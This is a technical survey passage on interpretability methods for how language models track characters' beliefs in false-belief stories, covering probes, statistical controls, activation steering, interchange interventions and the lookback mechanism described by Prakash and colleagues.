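A linear probe on 128 activations has 129 parameters, one weight per activation and a bias, so fitting it to 129 points means solving 129 linear equations in 129 unknowns. These equations have a solution whenever the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three on one line. Any labelling of up to 129 such points is therefore linearly separable, and 100% training accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode a character's beliefs. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that even with twice as many points, 258, half of all possible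 labellings are separable. The residual stream of Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers at each token, so a linear probe there could fit arbitrary labels to all 5,000 test items in BigToM.

Testing on held-out stories solves this problem, but trying many heads creates another. Imagine that none of the 1,024 heads carries any information about belief, that their scores are independent, and that the test set has 200 stories. Each head scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 such scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average:

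50% + 3.2 × 3.5% ≈ 61%.

A researcher who reported only the best head would seem to have found a weak but real signal. To limit the risk of a false alarm across all the heads to 5%, the best score would have to be above roughly 64%. Picking the head on one set of stories and reporting its accuracy on another is safer still. In practice, heads are not independent, because they process the same text and neighbouring heads read the same residual stream, so lucky scores can also cluster in what looks like a meaningful region of the network.

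Zhu and colleagues' results are too high for this explanation. Even with only 100 test items, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would score about 66%, well below 78%. Their statistics are weaker than they look, though. They tested whether the ten best heads exceeded 75%, but corrected for only ten comparisons even though they had chosen those heads from 1,024. With the full correction, four of the ten heads for the character's belief would fail that test, though all ten would still easily beat chance. The narrow confidence intervals, about one point either way, come from repeatedly splitting the same stories, so they are little guide to how a head would do on other kinds of stories.

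### What else the probe could be reading

A probe that beats chance on new stories has detected something correlated with the belief label, which may not be the belief itself. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out such confounds in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. They trained probes on the residual streams of twelve models, then repeated the training with the belief labels shuffled at random among the inputs. The probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. They also compressed the activations to between two and 1,000 main directions of variation, and found that a probe with far fewer weights could usually recover most of the original accuracy. They conclude from these controls that the probes pick up structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

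Neither shuffling the labels nor compressing the activations shows whether the original probe relied on the character's belief or on a word that happened to go with it. No probe can predict random labels on held-out stories, however powerful it is and whatever information it uses. Shuffling is still worth doing because a score above chance would reveal a mistake in the testing, such as the same input appearing in both training and test data. Compressing the activations addresses the concern that the probe has too many weights, but a spurious cue can easily survive in a few dimensions.

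Bortoletto and colleagues cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang for the shuffling, but the test Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 is more demanding. They studied probes for grammar, and as a control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept throughout training and testing. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can learn them by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real grammar minus its accuracy on the control task. A similar control for stories about belief could give every pair of colours a random label, so that stories about blue and red cups are always labelled "yes" and stories about green and black ones "no". If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns who has a false belief, it can memorise combinations of words, and its score on belief is weak evidence that the model represents beliefs.

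Two further controls measure how much the trained network contributes. In the first, researchers fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same layers but random weights. Random layers still pass on a good deal of information about the words, so this probe may do better than chance, and only the difference in accuracy between the two probes can be due to what the network learned. In the second, researchers fit a probe to the input words alone, without the network.

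The wording of the statements alone could explain much of why reality is so easy to decode. In most of the BigToM stories that Zhu and colleagues print, something goes wrong: a monkey eats the mangoes, a cat crushes the tomatoes, or the power fails. Of the two statements, the one describing damage is usually true, so a probe could often pick it out without any information about the story. That would fit a result from Bortoletto and colleagues, who decoded reality with 95% accuracy from Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. Both groups treat the reality label as the model's own belief, but by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, that needs far more evidence than one accurate probe. The cue is less useful for decoding the character's belief, because the character believes each statement in one ending and disbelieves it in the other.

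The four versions of each story can also cause trouble if some are in the training data and others in the test data. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes for the character's belief scored *below* chance in early layers. They attribute this to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing and raised all such scores to 50%. But overfitting to noise should give about 50%, so it doesn't explain lower scores. One possible cause is that the final token's vector in an early layer reflects little more than the last few words of the statement, and is almost identical whether or not Noor saw the swap. If a probe has memorised "almond milk" as "yes" from one ending, it will be wrong when tested on the other. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split would prevent this.

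The hardest test is transfer to a new type of story. BigToM stories typically say outright whether the character noticed the change, so a probe may depend on the word "not" near the end. Stories in ToMi, an older collection, don't say this. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar, Owen moves the belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the reader has to infer that Evelyn missed it. When Zhu and colleagues trained new probes on ToMi, a few heads in the middle layers again separated the character's perspective from reality. Heads that did well on one collection tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.86), but the directions the probes found were only moderately similar.

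This is encouraging, but training new probes is an easier test than applying the old ones unchanged. Heads in the first layers would do badly on both collections anyway, which alone produces some correlation. A stricter test would fit a probe only to stories in which Carol sees who paints the cup, then apply it to stories in which she learns the colour some other way. If the probe relied on the word "sees", its accuracy should drop sharply.

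Zhu and colleagues also traced which words in a story most affected an activation's position along the direction they had found. These were mainly the words describing what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A reader would need these words to infer the character's belief, but a rule about "sees" and "does not see" would also depend on them.

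### Size, training and wording

Zhu and colleagues had examined only models of one size, already trained to follow instructions. Bortoletto and colleagues compared six versions of Llama-2 and six of Pythia, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In all of them, probes could decode the true state of the world almost from the first layers. The character's belief became decodable in the middle layers, with accuracy that depended strongly on the model. The best probe reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is probably because Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as much text.

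Further training as a chat assistant improved the accuracy of the best probe most in small models. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, by 11 in the 13-billion version and by 5 in the 70-billion version. The paper fits curves to the relation between size and accuracy, but almost any smooth curve will fit three sizes of Llama-2, so the results support only the direction of the trend.

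Behavioural results are consistent with this. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) followed Pythia and OLMo 2 models through their training. Success on false-belief tasks required a large enough model and enough training text, and appeared rather late. Later training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers helped most with false-belief stories that never mention thinking, which are the hardest to pass on wording alone. But when the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was asked about the character who always knows where the object is, its answers still shifted with what the *other* character knew. A probe might therefore decode a belief from such a model fairly accurately even though the model does not reliably link that belief to the right character.

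Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt in four ways that leave Noor's belief as it was:

- ten random tokens before the statement
- a second statement, taken from an unrelated story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- a sentence giving the character's initial belief, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk

Only the sentence about the initial belief improved the decoding of beliefs. The other three generally made it worse, including the note about time, which had been expected to help. The unrelated statement made it worse in every model. Decoding of reality hardly declined, staying at around 95% even with the unrelated statement.

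The paper calls the representations of other people's beliefs brittle. That is probably right about what can be read at the final token, where the paper looked. But random words or a second statement may change only what the model stores at that token, while the information about Noor remains at an earlier one. This distinction is little help to someone who wants to monitor a deployed system, because real conversations contain far more irrelevant text than ten random tokens.

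### Images and video

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with accompanying text. They used video because it can show who saw what, which is often stated outright in written stories. Two agents move around three rooms on a small grid. When one closes a door, that agent can no longer perceive what happens on the other side and may end up with a false belief, as in the Sally-Anne test. Li and colleagues trained a probe for every attention head in two models that process both video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers onwards separated "correct" from "incorrect" inputs.

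An input counted as correct only if it showed the right agent's perspective and stated the right conclusion about that agent's belief. This is a problem because a probe can do well on such labels partly by detecting that the video and the text do not match. The data were also scarce, with 148 samples for training and validation, a quarter of them held out. If each sample supplies one activation, there are only 111 training points in 128 dimensions, so a probe can separate them under any labelling. On the 37 validation points, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would score about 76% by chance. Chance cannot easily explain a large number of good heads, but it makes the ranking of the heads unreliable.

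*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, used real first-person videos with questions about the goals, beliefs and next actions of the person wearing the camera, and no text describing the scene. The researchers trained two probes on each attention head. The first had to distinguish the original video from a copy with small pixel changes computed to make the model answer wrongly, and probes on heads in many layers could do this. The second had to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one while the video stayed the same. The heads where this worked best were concentrated in the middle layers.

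The location agrees with the results from written stories, but neither probe compares a belief with reality. A head that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones might respond to how plausible an answer is given what the video shows. Liu and colleagues also found that the internal patterns for goals, beliefs and actions differed from one another. By contrast, the directions Zhu and colleagues found for three tasks about belief and action were very similar, possibly because the written tasks all use the same few story templates.

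### What follows from a good score

Suppose a probe decodes Carol's belief from held-out stories, does better than it would on the words alone or on an untrained network, and keeps working when she learns the colour in a new way. Then information about her belief is present at that layer and token, in a form that a simple calculation can extract. With this result, a researcher knows where to intervene and can treat the crudest shortcuts as unlikely explanations for the probe's success.

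A probe's ability to decode a character's belief from activations doesn't show that the network itself extracts that information. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B directly what characters believed, it was right in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief stories. A probe on the best attention head got 76% of the false beliefs right. The prompts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Perhaps the model represents the belief in its middle layers but then answers according to what is actually true. Or perhaps the probe, which the researchers trained on the correct labels, combines information that the model never uses together. The probe's accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

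Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that a model uses the decoded belief to answer. Steele and colleagues found a belief label that a probe could decode without error but that had no causal effect on the answer. Zhu and colleagues, and later Bortoletto and colleagues, changed their models' answers by steering, which comes much closer to showing that a model uses such information.

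## Testing whether the network uses what was decoded

Later layers respond to only part of what the residual stream contains. In the simplest case, a unit in one of those layers computes a weighted sum u·h of the entries in a token's vector h. If h changes in a direction perpendicular to u, the sum stays the same. Information about Noor's belief could lie along a direction that affects no later unit. A probe would then find the information, but the network's answers would not depend on it.

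Unused information like this can easily build up. An attention head that copies the word "blue" to a later token may also copy other details of the sentence. When Zhu and colleagues recorded the model's activations, nobody had asked it what Noor believed, so the information had little use at that point.

For example, Steele and colleagues could decode a belief label without error in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The label, read with a probe at the colour word, showed whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, but the value slot there did not distinguish the two. The label may still matter for something else. Williams and colleagues recommend a philosophical sense of "representation" in which information that drives no behaviour does not count.

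### Steering

The simplest way to test for use is to add a vector to the activations and see whether the answers change:

h' = h + αv.

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength. Zhu and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention, which acts on the outputs of the attention heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads,

x' = x + ασθ,

where θ is the direction found by the probe and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it. They made this addition for every token the model generated, and chose α and the number of heads by searching over a grid of values. They then asked BigToM questions with two possible answers. The last column of the table gives the share of stories in which the model was right both when the character saw the change and when they missed it.

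| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | "It is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | "The character believes it, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
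| DeepSeek-7B | Random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | "The character believes it, but it is not true" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The combined direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. The direction for the character's belief alone had no noticeable effect, even though it was the one that had decoded the belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality masked its effect.

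Another possible reason is that the best direction for reading a belief may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the "yes" and "no" activations have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), because it corrects for correlated noise, whereas the activations differ on average by μ₁ − μ₀. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites several studies in which the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it.

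Steering also can't have improved Mistral's answers by supplying the missing belief, because the added vector was the same whether or not Noor saw the swap and so contained no information about what she saw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model originally favours almond milk, which is really in the pitcher, by 3 units of log odds when she saw the swap and by 1 unit when she didn't. It answers "almond milk" both times. If steering shifts both values by 2 units towards oat milk, the model correctly answers "almond milk" when she saw the swap and "oat milk" when she didn't. Steering could therefore reveal a distinction that the model already made but that was too weak to change its answer.

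A shift towards the outdated answer can also raise accuracy on false beliefs while lowering it on true ones, so the last column matters most. DeepSeek gained 27 percentage points on false beliefs and lost 10 on true ones. The share of stories with both versions right rose by only one point, less than it did with random directions.

### Transfer to other questions

If the network uses its representation of Noor's belief generally, changing that representation should also affect its prediction of what she will do. Zhu and colleagues therefore took the combined direction from the belief questions and applied it to two other tasks. In one, the network has to predict what a character will do from what they saw. In the other, it has to infer what the character believes from what they did.

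On questions about actions, accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40% in Mistral and from 48% to 57% in DeepSeek. On questions about inferring beliefs from actions, accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 22% to 38% in Mistral and from 50% to 57% in DeepSeek. But on the same questions, Mistral's accuracy in true-belief stories fell from 91% to 73%, and the share of stories that DeepSeek answered correctly in both versions did not improve.

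Bortoletto and colleagues obtained much larger effects with contrastive activation addition. This method needs no probe. For N stories p, each with a desired completion c⁺ and an undesired one c⁻, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream at a given layer,

v = (1/N) Σ [h(p, c⁺) − h(p, c⁻)],

and added a multiple of it at every token after the prompt. They computed the vectors only from questions about what a character believes after seeing or missing a change, and used them for all three tasks. These are the shares of stories in which two of their Llama-2 models got both versions right:

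| Model | Task | No steering | Inference-time intervention | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B-chat | Belief from perception | 47% | 59% | 91% |
| 13B-chat | Action from perception | 38% | 47% | 54% |
| 13B-chat | Belief from action | 31% | 48% | 87% |
| 70B | Belief from perception | 78% | 78% | 95% |
| 70B | Action from perception | 48% | 50% | 73% |
| 70B | Belief from action | 32% | 37% | 83% |

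The vector's advantage over inference-time intervention is consistent with the point about reading and changing a belief, because the vector is a difference between averages rather than a set of probe weights. But the vector also acts on the residual stream, while inference-time intervention acts on single heads, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the advantage.

Some of the starting scores suggest another explanation for the gains in small models. Without steering, the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both together, in all three tasks. Its chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55% in two of them. The scores would look like this if one model always chose the first option and the other the second, and the right answer was in the same position in both versions of each story. Steering that disrupted this pattern could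 raise the score without affecting any belief. But it could not explain why the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 91% on both versions together, which required distinguishing characters who saw the change from those who missed it.

Bortoletto and colleagues also replaced the event in the story with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte, so that there was no false belief to track. Steering improved the results here too. They take this as a sign that steering doesn't harm other abilities, but it could also mean that the vector makes the model answer correctly more often in general.

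### How much a random direction can do

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its answers, this supports a claim about that particular direction only if adding other directions of the same size changes fewer answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which something has one colour in reality and another in an alternative setting, such as a painting. They subtracted the average activation for one setting from the average for the other to get a direction. Adding it to the residual stream flipped 48% of the model's answers, and the effect was stable when they repeated the experiment.

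They then tried 20 random directions of the same length, giving each the same choice of strengths as the hand-built direction. The random directions flipped between 16% and 58% of answers, with an average of 40%, so the hand-built direction's result was well within their range. A single random direction would have been a poor control. Three random directions tested at one layer, with everything else unchanged, flipped between 2% and 57% of answers, so the hand-built direction could have looked either powerful or useless depending on which one it was compared with.

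Random vectors may flip so many answers because each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If two colours are almost equally likely, even a small disturbance can decide between them. Picking the best of several strengths for each direction raises the score further. Even 20 random draws give only a modest test, because if the real direction were just another random one, it would beat all 20 about one time in 21 (4.8%).

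This result does not overturn the studies of BigToM, which used different models and tasks. In Mistral, random directions changed accuracy by at most three points, so they probably do not explain a rise from 33% to 66%. They are a more serious concern for DeepSeek's smaller gains. On its questions about actions in false-belief stories, Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 47% and 42% with random directions in two comparisons, against 48% without steering. A rise to 57% is less convincing when a random direction can lower accuracy by six points. The most useful test of the much larger gains that Bortoletto and colleagues report would compare them with the gains from many random vectors, added at the same layers and with the same freedom to choose the strength.

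### Swapping part of one run into another

An interchange intervention avoids the choice of strength, because it takes the new values from a real run of the network. Suppose the base text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" and the donor text is the same with "red" in place of "blue". One swap goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the donor text and record the vector at one layer, at the final "is".
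2. Run it on the base text as far as the same layer and token.
3. Replace part of the base vector with the corresponding part of the donor vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish their work and see whether the answer is "red".

The prediction is more specific than in most steering experiments because the answer has to change to the donor's colour, not just any other colour. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of swaps that give the predicted answer.

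What a swap shows depends on which part the researcher replaces. If the researcher replaces the whole vector at the final token of the last layer, the answer has to change, because the network calculates its answer from that vector. This doesn't show how the network arrived at "blue". In lower layers, a whole vector contains many things besides Anna's belief, including grammar and the topic of the text. The researcher therefore needs to find a smaller part that is enough to change the colour in the answer.

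Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. If the vector has d numbers, the researcher chooses a small number k and looks for k directions in the d-dimensional space, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. These form the columns of a matrix R, and the swap is

h' = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_donor − h_base).

The product Rᵀ(h_donor − h_base) gives the difference between the two runs along the k directions, and multiplying by R turns it back into a vector of d numbers. Adding that vector to h_base gives an activation that matches the donor along the k directions and the base in every direction orthogonal to them.

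For instance, with d = 2 and k = 1, let R be the column (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (1, 2) and h_donor = (4, 1). The difference h_donor − h_base is (3, −1), and its component along R is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The new vector is therefore (1, 2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 2.8), which has the donor's value of 3.2 along R and keeps the base's value at right angles to R.

To train R, the researcher starts with arbitrary directions, makes swaps on a batch of text pairs and calculates the probability that the network answers with the donor's colour. Gradient descent then adjusts R to raise that probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. In their study of paintings and other settings, Steele and colleagues used about 150 of these steps, with 16 items per batch and 160 to 240 items in all.

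In a residual stream with 2,048 numbers per token, four directions already take 8,192, so R, like a probe, has to prove itself on texts that had no part in training. These are the results on such texts for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where a successful swap changes the answer to the colour in the painting:

| Part swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
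| The difference between the two averages | 58.3% |
| One direction found by DAS | 88.3% |
| Two directions found by DAS | 96.7% |
| Four, eight or 16 directions found by DAS | 100% |

Here too, the hand-built direction did no better than a random one, but DAS found directions that did. Over three repetitions, a single DAS direction succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a random one. Steele and colleagues attribute the high random score to colour information that leaks through any direction when they insert the donor's full value. The evidence for a special subspace is therefore the margin of about 42 points over a random direction, rather than the perfect score.

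They made these swaps at layer 34 of 36, after the layers where they found the attention heads that write the two colours to the output. A swap that late may do little more than replace an answer the network has almost finished computing. This concern applies less to their results from Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, where they intervened just past the middle of the network. In both models, intervening on one DAS direction succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 58% and 70% for the baselines.

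Tests on new texts also give only limited evidence of generalization if the texts follow the same template. In their work on belief, Steele and colleagues tested on 72 to 96 new items per experiment, but all used a few sentence patterns and a small set of colours. They describe the experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism, not as evidence about language in general.

Another limitation is that researchers normally have to work out in advance what each swap should do. Muratore and Mathis instead use a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. They take the target from the model's own answer to the donor text, even if that answer is wrong. On science questions, the resulting subspace matched the model's answers better than one trained on the official solutions. They did not test beliefs, but their approach could help find a state in which the network has misjudged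 what Carol believes.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

A successful swap shows that the chosen subspace *can* control the answer. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that it may do so through a pathway that plays no part in the network's ordinary runs. A small example makes the problem clear. Let an activation consist of three numbers, a, b and c, and let the network answer "red" when the score

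s = c + 3b

is positive and "blue" when it is negative. The number a follows the colour but has no influence on the score, so it is idle. The number b could have a strong influence but is always zero in normal runs, so it is dormant. Only c both follows the colour and determines the answer.

| Activation | a | b | c | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue story | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Blue |
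| Red story | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Red |
| Blue story, c swapped | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Red |
| Blue story, equal mixture of a and b swapped | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Red |
| Blue story, same mixture removed | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Red |

Swapping a alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does swapping b alone, since b is zero in both stories. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines them, does. The two stories differ along this direction because they differ in a, and the swap changes b by half the difference in a. The answer then becomes "red" even though c still stands for blue. This misleading direction also moves the score further than the true one, to 2 instead of 1. Since DAS optimizes for the direction that makes the donor's answer most probable, it may find the misleading one instead of the true one.

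One proposed safeguard is to remove the subspace from an ordinary run, with no donor, by calculating

h' = h − R Rᵀh.

If the network normally relies on a subspace, removing it should make the network's answers worse. Steele and colleagues removed the router, the subspace that selects between belief and reality when the network processes the question. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the answers intact. They conclude that the network normally uses the router.

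The test is useful, but the last row of the table shows that it cannot exclude this kind of illusion. Removing the mixture of a and b also disturbs b, so the answer changes even though the network never used the mixture. The OLMo-2 results also suggest that setting a coordinate to zero may itself push the network towards one of the answers. When Steele and colleagues removed the corresponding subspace for reality, accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2%, with answers shifting towards the believed colour. But the model usually gives the real colour when the question does not specify a point of view, so if the removal had only deleted the instruction to report reality, many answers should have stayed correct.

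In the toy example, swapping a and b separately is enough to expose the illusion. This is harder in a real residual stream because many later components read from it, and a direction that doesn't affect one may affect another.

### When the map does the work

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2025. To compare a network with a simple algorithm, such as "store Anna's belief, then report it", a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

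An unrestricted map is like a dictionary. The network produces a different activation for each story, and the researcher gives each one an entry such as "Anna believes blue, story 17". To make a swap, they change the entry to "Anna believes red, story 17" and look up its activation. The researcher can fill that entry in advance with an activation that makes the network answer "red". Every swap then succeeds, even if the network doesn't represent Anna's belief, because the dictionary supplies that information. Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect swaps this way even in language models with random weights.

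Steele and colleagues reply that DAS allows only linear maps, which can select directions but cannot look up stories one by one. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for the same reason. But linear maps, like linear probes, can miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, so a failed search with DAS is weak evidence that the network has no model of Anna's belief.

Steele and colleagues also compare each trained subspace with random ones of the same size. This shows what swapping an untrained subspace can do, but R has an advantage because it was fitted to the task. A stricter control, as with probes, would be to train R the same way on a copy of the network with random weights.

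The strongest reply is that if a mechanism is real, it should predict the model's behaviour on tasks other than the one used to find it. For example, Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained on stories that state Anna's belief also worked when the model had to infer the belief from what a character saw. This would be surprising if R had only fitted the training texts. But the subspace could still hold whichever colour the model is about to name, rather than the character's belief, because the answer was a colour in both cases.

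Another of their experiments asked the model to report an object's colour and to choose who should get the object. The text stated the colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose. In the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, swapping the colour subspace always changed the reported colour and never the person. Swapping the person subspace always changed the person, but also changed the colour 32% of the time. The effects were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases.

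These texts were about an object's actual colour, and each result comes from a single training run, but the results matter for tests of belief. A swap that changes only the word after "Carol thinks the cup is" may have altered the network's output about her belief but not whatever it uses to predict her actions.

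## How one language model tracks who believes what

A single swap can show that some part of the activations controls the answer. Researchers need many swaps, at different words and in different layers, to work out how the network arrives at that answer. Prakash and colleagues ran such a series on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer chat model from Meta, and presented the results at ICLR in 2026. They propose the most detailed algorithm so far for how a language model tracks beliefs.

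They needed stories in which they could change one thing and leave the rest intact, which BigToM rarely allows. In one of its stories, for example, someone opens a gate to let floodwater out, and if the gate stays shut the rest of the story makes no sense. They therefore built a new collection, CausalToM, from four templates. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Three of the templates also say who can see whom. The instructions tell the model that characters have beliefs only about what they did or could observe, and that it should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. Each story allows four questions:

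| What does ... believe ... contains? | Neither sees the other | Only Bob sees the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, the jar | Beer | Beer |
| Bob, the cup | Unknown | Coffee |
| Carla, the jar | Unknown | Unknown |
| Carla, the cup | Coffee | Coffee |

Only three of the 15 models tested scored above 80% both on stories without statements about who sees whom and on stories with them. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without the statements and 92% with them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 96% and 91%, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 88% and 97%. Smaller models often failed specifically when the stories included these statements. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 95% to 72%. Each swapping experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly.

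### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID. This is a pattern in a small part of the activations that marks something as the first or second of its kind in the text, whatever its name. Bob, the jar and beer are character 1, object 1 and state 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are character 2, object 2 and state 2. Prakash and colleagues credit the idea to Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui, who studied sentences such as "Box Z contains coffee" and showed in 2024 that editing these IDs changes which contents a model assigns to a box.

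The model uses the IDs in a procedure that the researchers call a lookback. It makes two copies of an ID. One, the address, stays at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model can use it to find the matching address and retrieve the payload.

Attention heads do the matching. A head at token t computes a query q = W_Q h_t from that token's vector, and a key k_s = W_K h_s from the vector of each token s that it can use. W_Q and W_K are matrices that the network learned in training. The weight the head gives to token s is

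exp(q·k_s / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all these tokens),

where d is the length of the query. The pointer and the address need not be identical, as long as the query and key computed from them have a large dot product. If the scaled product is 6 for the matching token and 0 for one other, the matching token gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 99.8% of the weight, and the head copies almost all its information from there.

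Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. By then the model has stored this at the words for the two drinks:

| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| "beer" | Character 1, object 1 | State 1 |
| "coffee" | Character 2, object 2 | State 2 |

In the binding lookback, the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply the pointer "character 2, object 2". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so an attention head brings the payload, "state 2", to the final token. In the answer lookback, "state 2" is the pointer. It matches a copy of the same ID at "coffee", and the payload is the word "coffee".

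If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "character 1, object 2", which matches neither address, and the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' published pseudocode has no step for this case. Attention weights always add to one, so a head retrieves something even when nothing matches. Some other part of the network must turn the mismatch into "unknown".

### Testing the answer lookback

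The model retrieves information from the same word twice, first an ID and then the drink. The evidence comes from swaps at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the model responds. In the base story, Bob fills the jar with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the donor story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the jar with, say, wine. The question in both is about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the donor story.

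If the donor's vector at the colon carries the word "tea", the base answer should change to "tea". If it carries the pointer "state 1", the remaining layers should fetch "beer", which is state 1 in the base story. A pointer made from Carla's name would lead back to "coffee".

From layer 34 to layer 52, the swap consistently changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the model seems to hold only the drink's position in the story for almost 20 layers, and then retrieve the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

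The result for "beer" is a little less surprising than it looks because the base story has only two drinks. A swap that only disrupted the right answer might often produce the other drink. This is less likely in a version with three characters, containers and drinks, where Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

They also repeated the swaps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, replacing only a small subspace of the vector, and got the same results. They chose a subset of up to 500 fixed directions in which the activations vary, rather than training directions freely as DAS does. This gives the method less freedom to create a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use.

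### Testing the binding lookback

To test whether the addresses are at the words for the drinks, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the donor's vector at "beer", and did the same for "coffee". If these vectors represented only the drinks, the replacement would leave the answer unchanged. But Bob comes second in the donor story, so its "beer" carries the address "character 2, object 2". The pointer for Carla and the cup should now lead to "beer", and the model's answer changed accordingly. The effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

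Another pair of experiments tested whether the model copies each ID twice. The donor story again had the characters and containers in reverse order, this time with new drinks. The researchers swapped the vectors at the names and containers, so that Carla and the cup received the IDs of character 1 and object 1. When they froze the vectors at "beer" and "coffee", the pointer changed but the addresses did not, and the model answered "beer". This worked between layers 20 and 34.

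They then made the same swap without freezing anything. The model could now recompute the addresses from the changed IDs, so the pointer and the address at "coffee" should change together and still match. As predicted, the answer did not reliably switch to "beer". If the IDs affected only the pointer, freezing the addresses would make no difference. If they affected only the addresses, the swap would do nothing once the addresses were frozen. Together, the two results support the claim that the pointer and the addresses come from the same source.

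### When Bob can see Carla

Unless the story says who sees whom, Bob knows nothing about the cup. If it adds that he can observe Carla's actions, the model has to connect him with a drink he did not pour. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a visibility lookback. In their account, the sentence about Bob and Carla produces a visibility ID. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer, which retrieves information about Carla.

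The test used pairs of stories that differ in whether Bob can see Carla. If a swap transfers the fact that Bob can see Carla, the model's answer about what Bob believes is in the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee".

- Swapping the vectors of the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23.
- Swapping those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31.
- Swapping both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

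Between layers 24 and 31, swapping either set alone was not enough. The researchers' explanation is that swapping one set leaves the other with an ID that no longer matches. That fits the result, but so would several attention heads copying the information across piece by piece in those layers. Swapping both sets would work under either explanation, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

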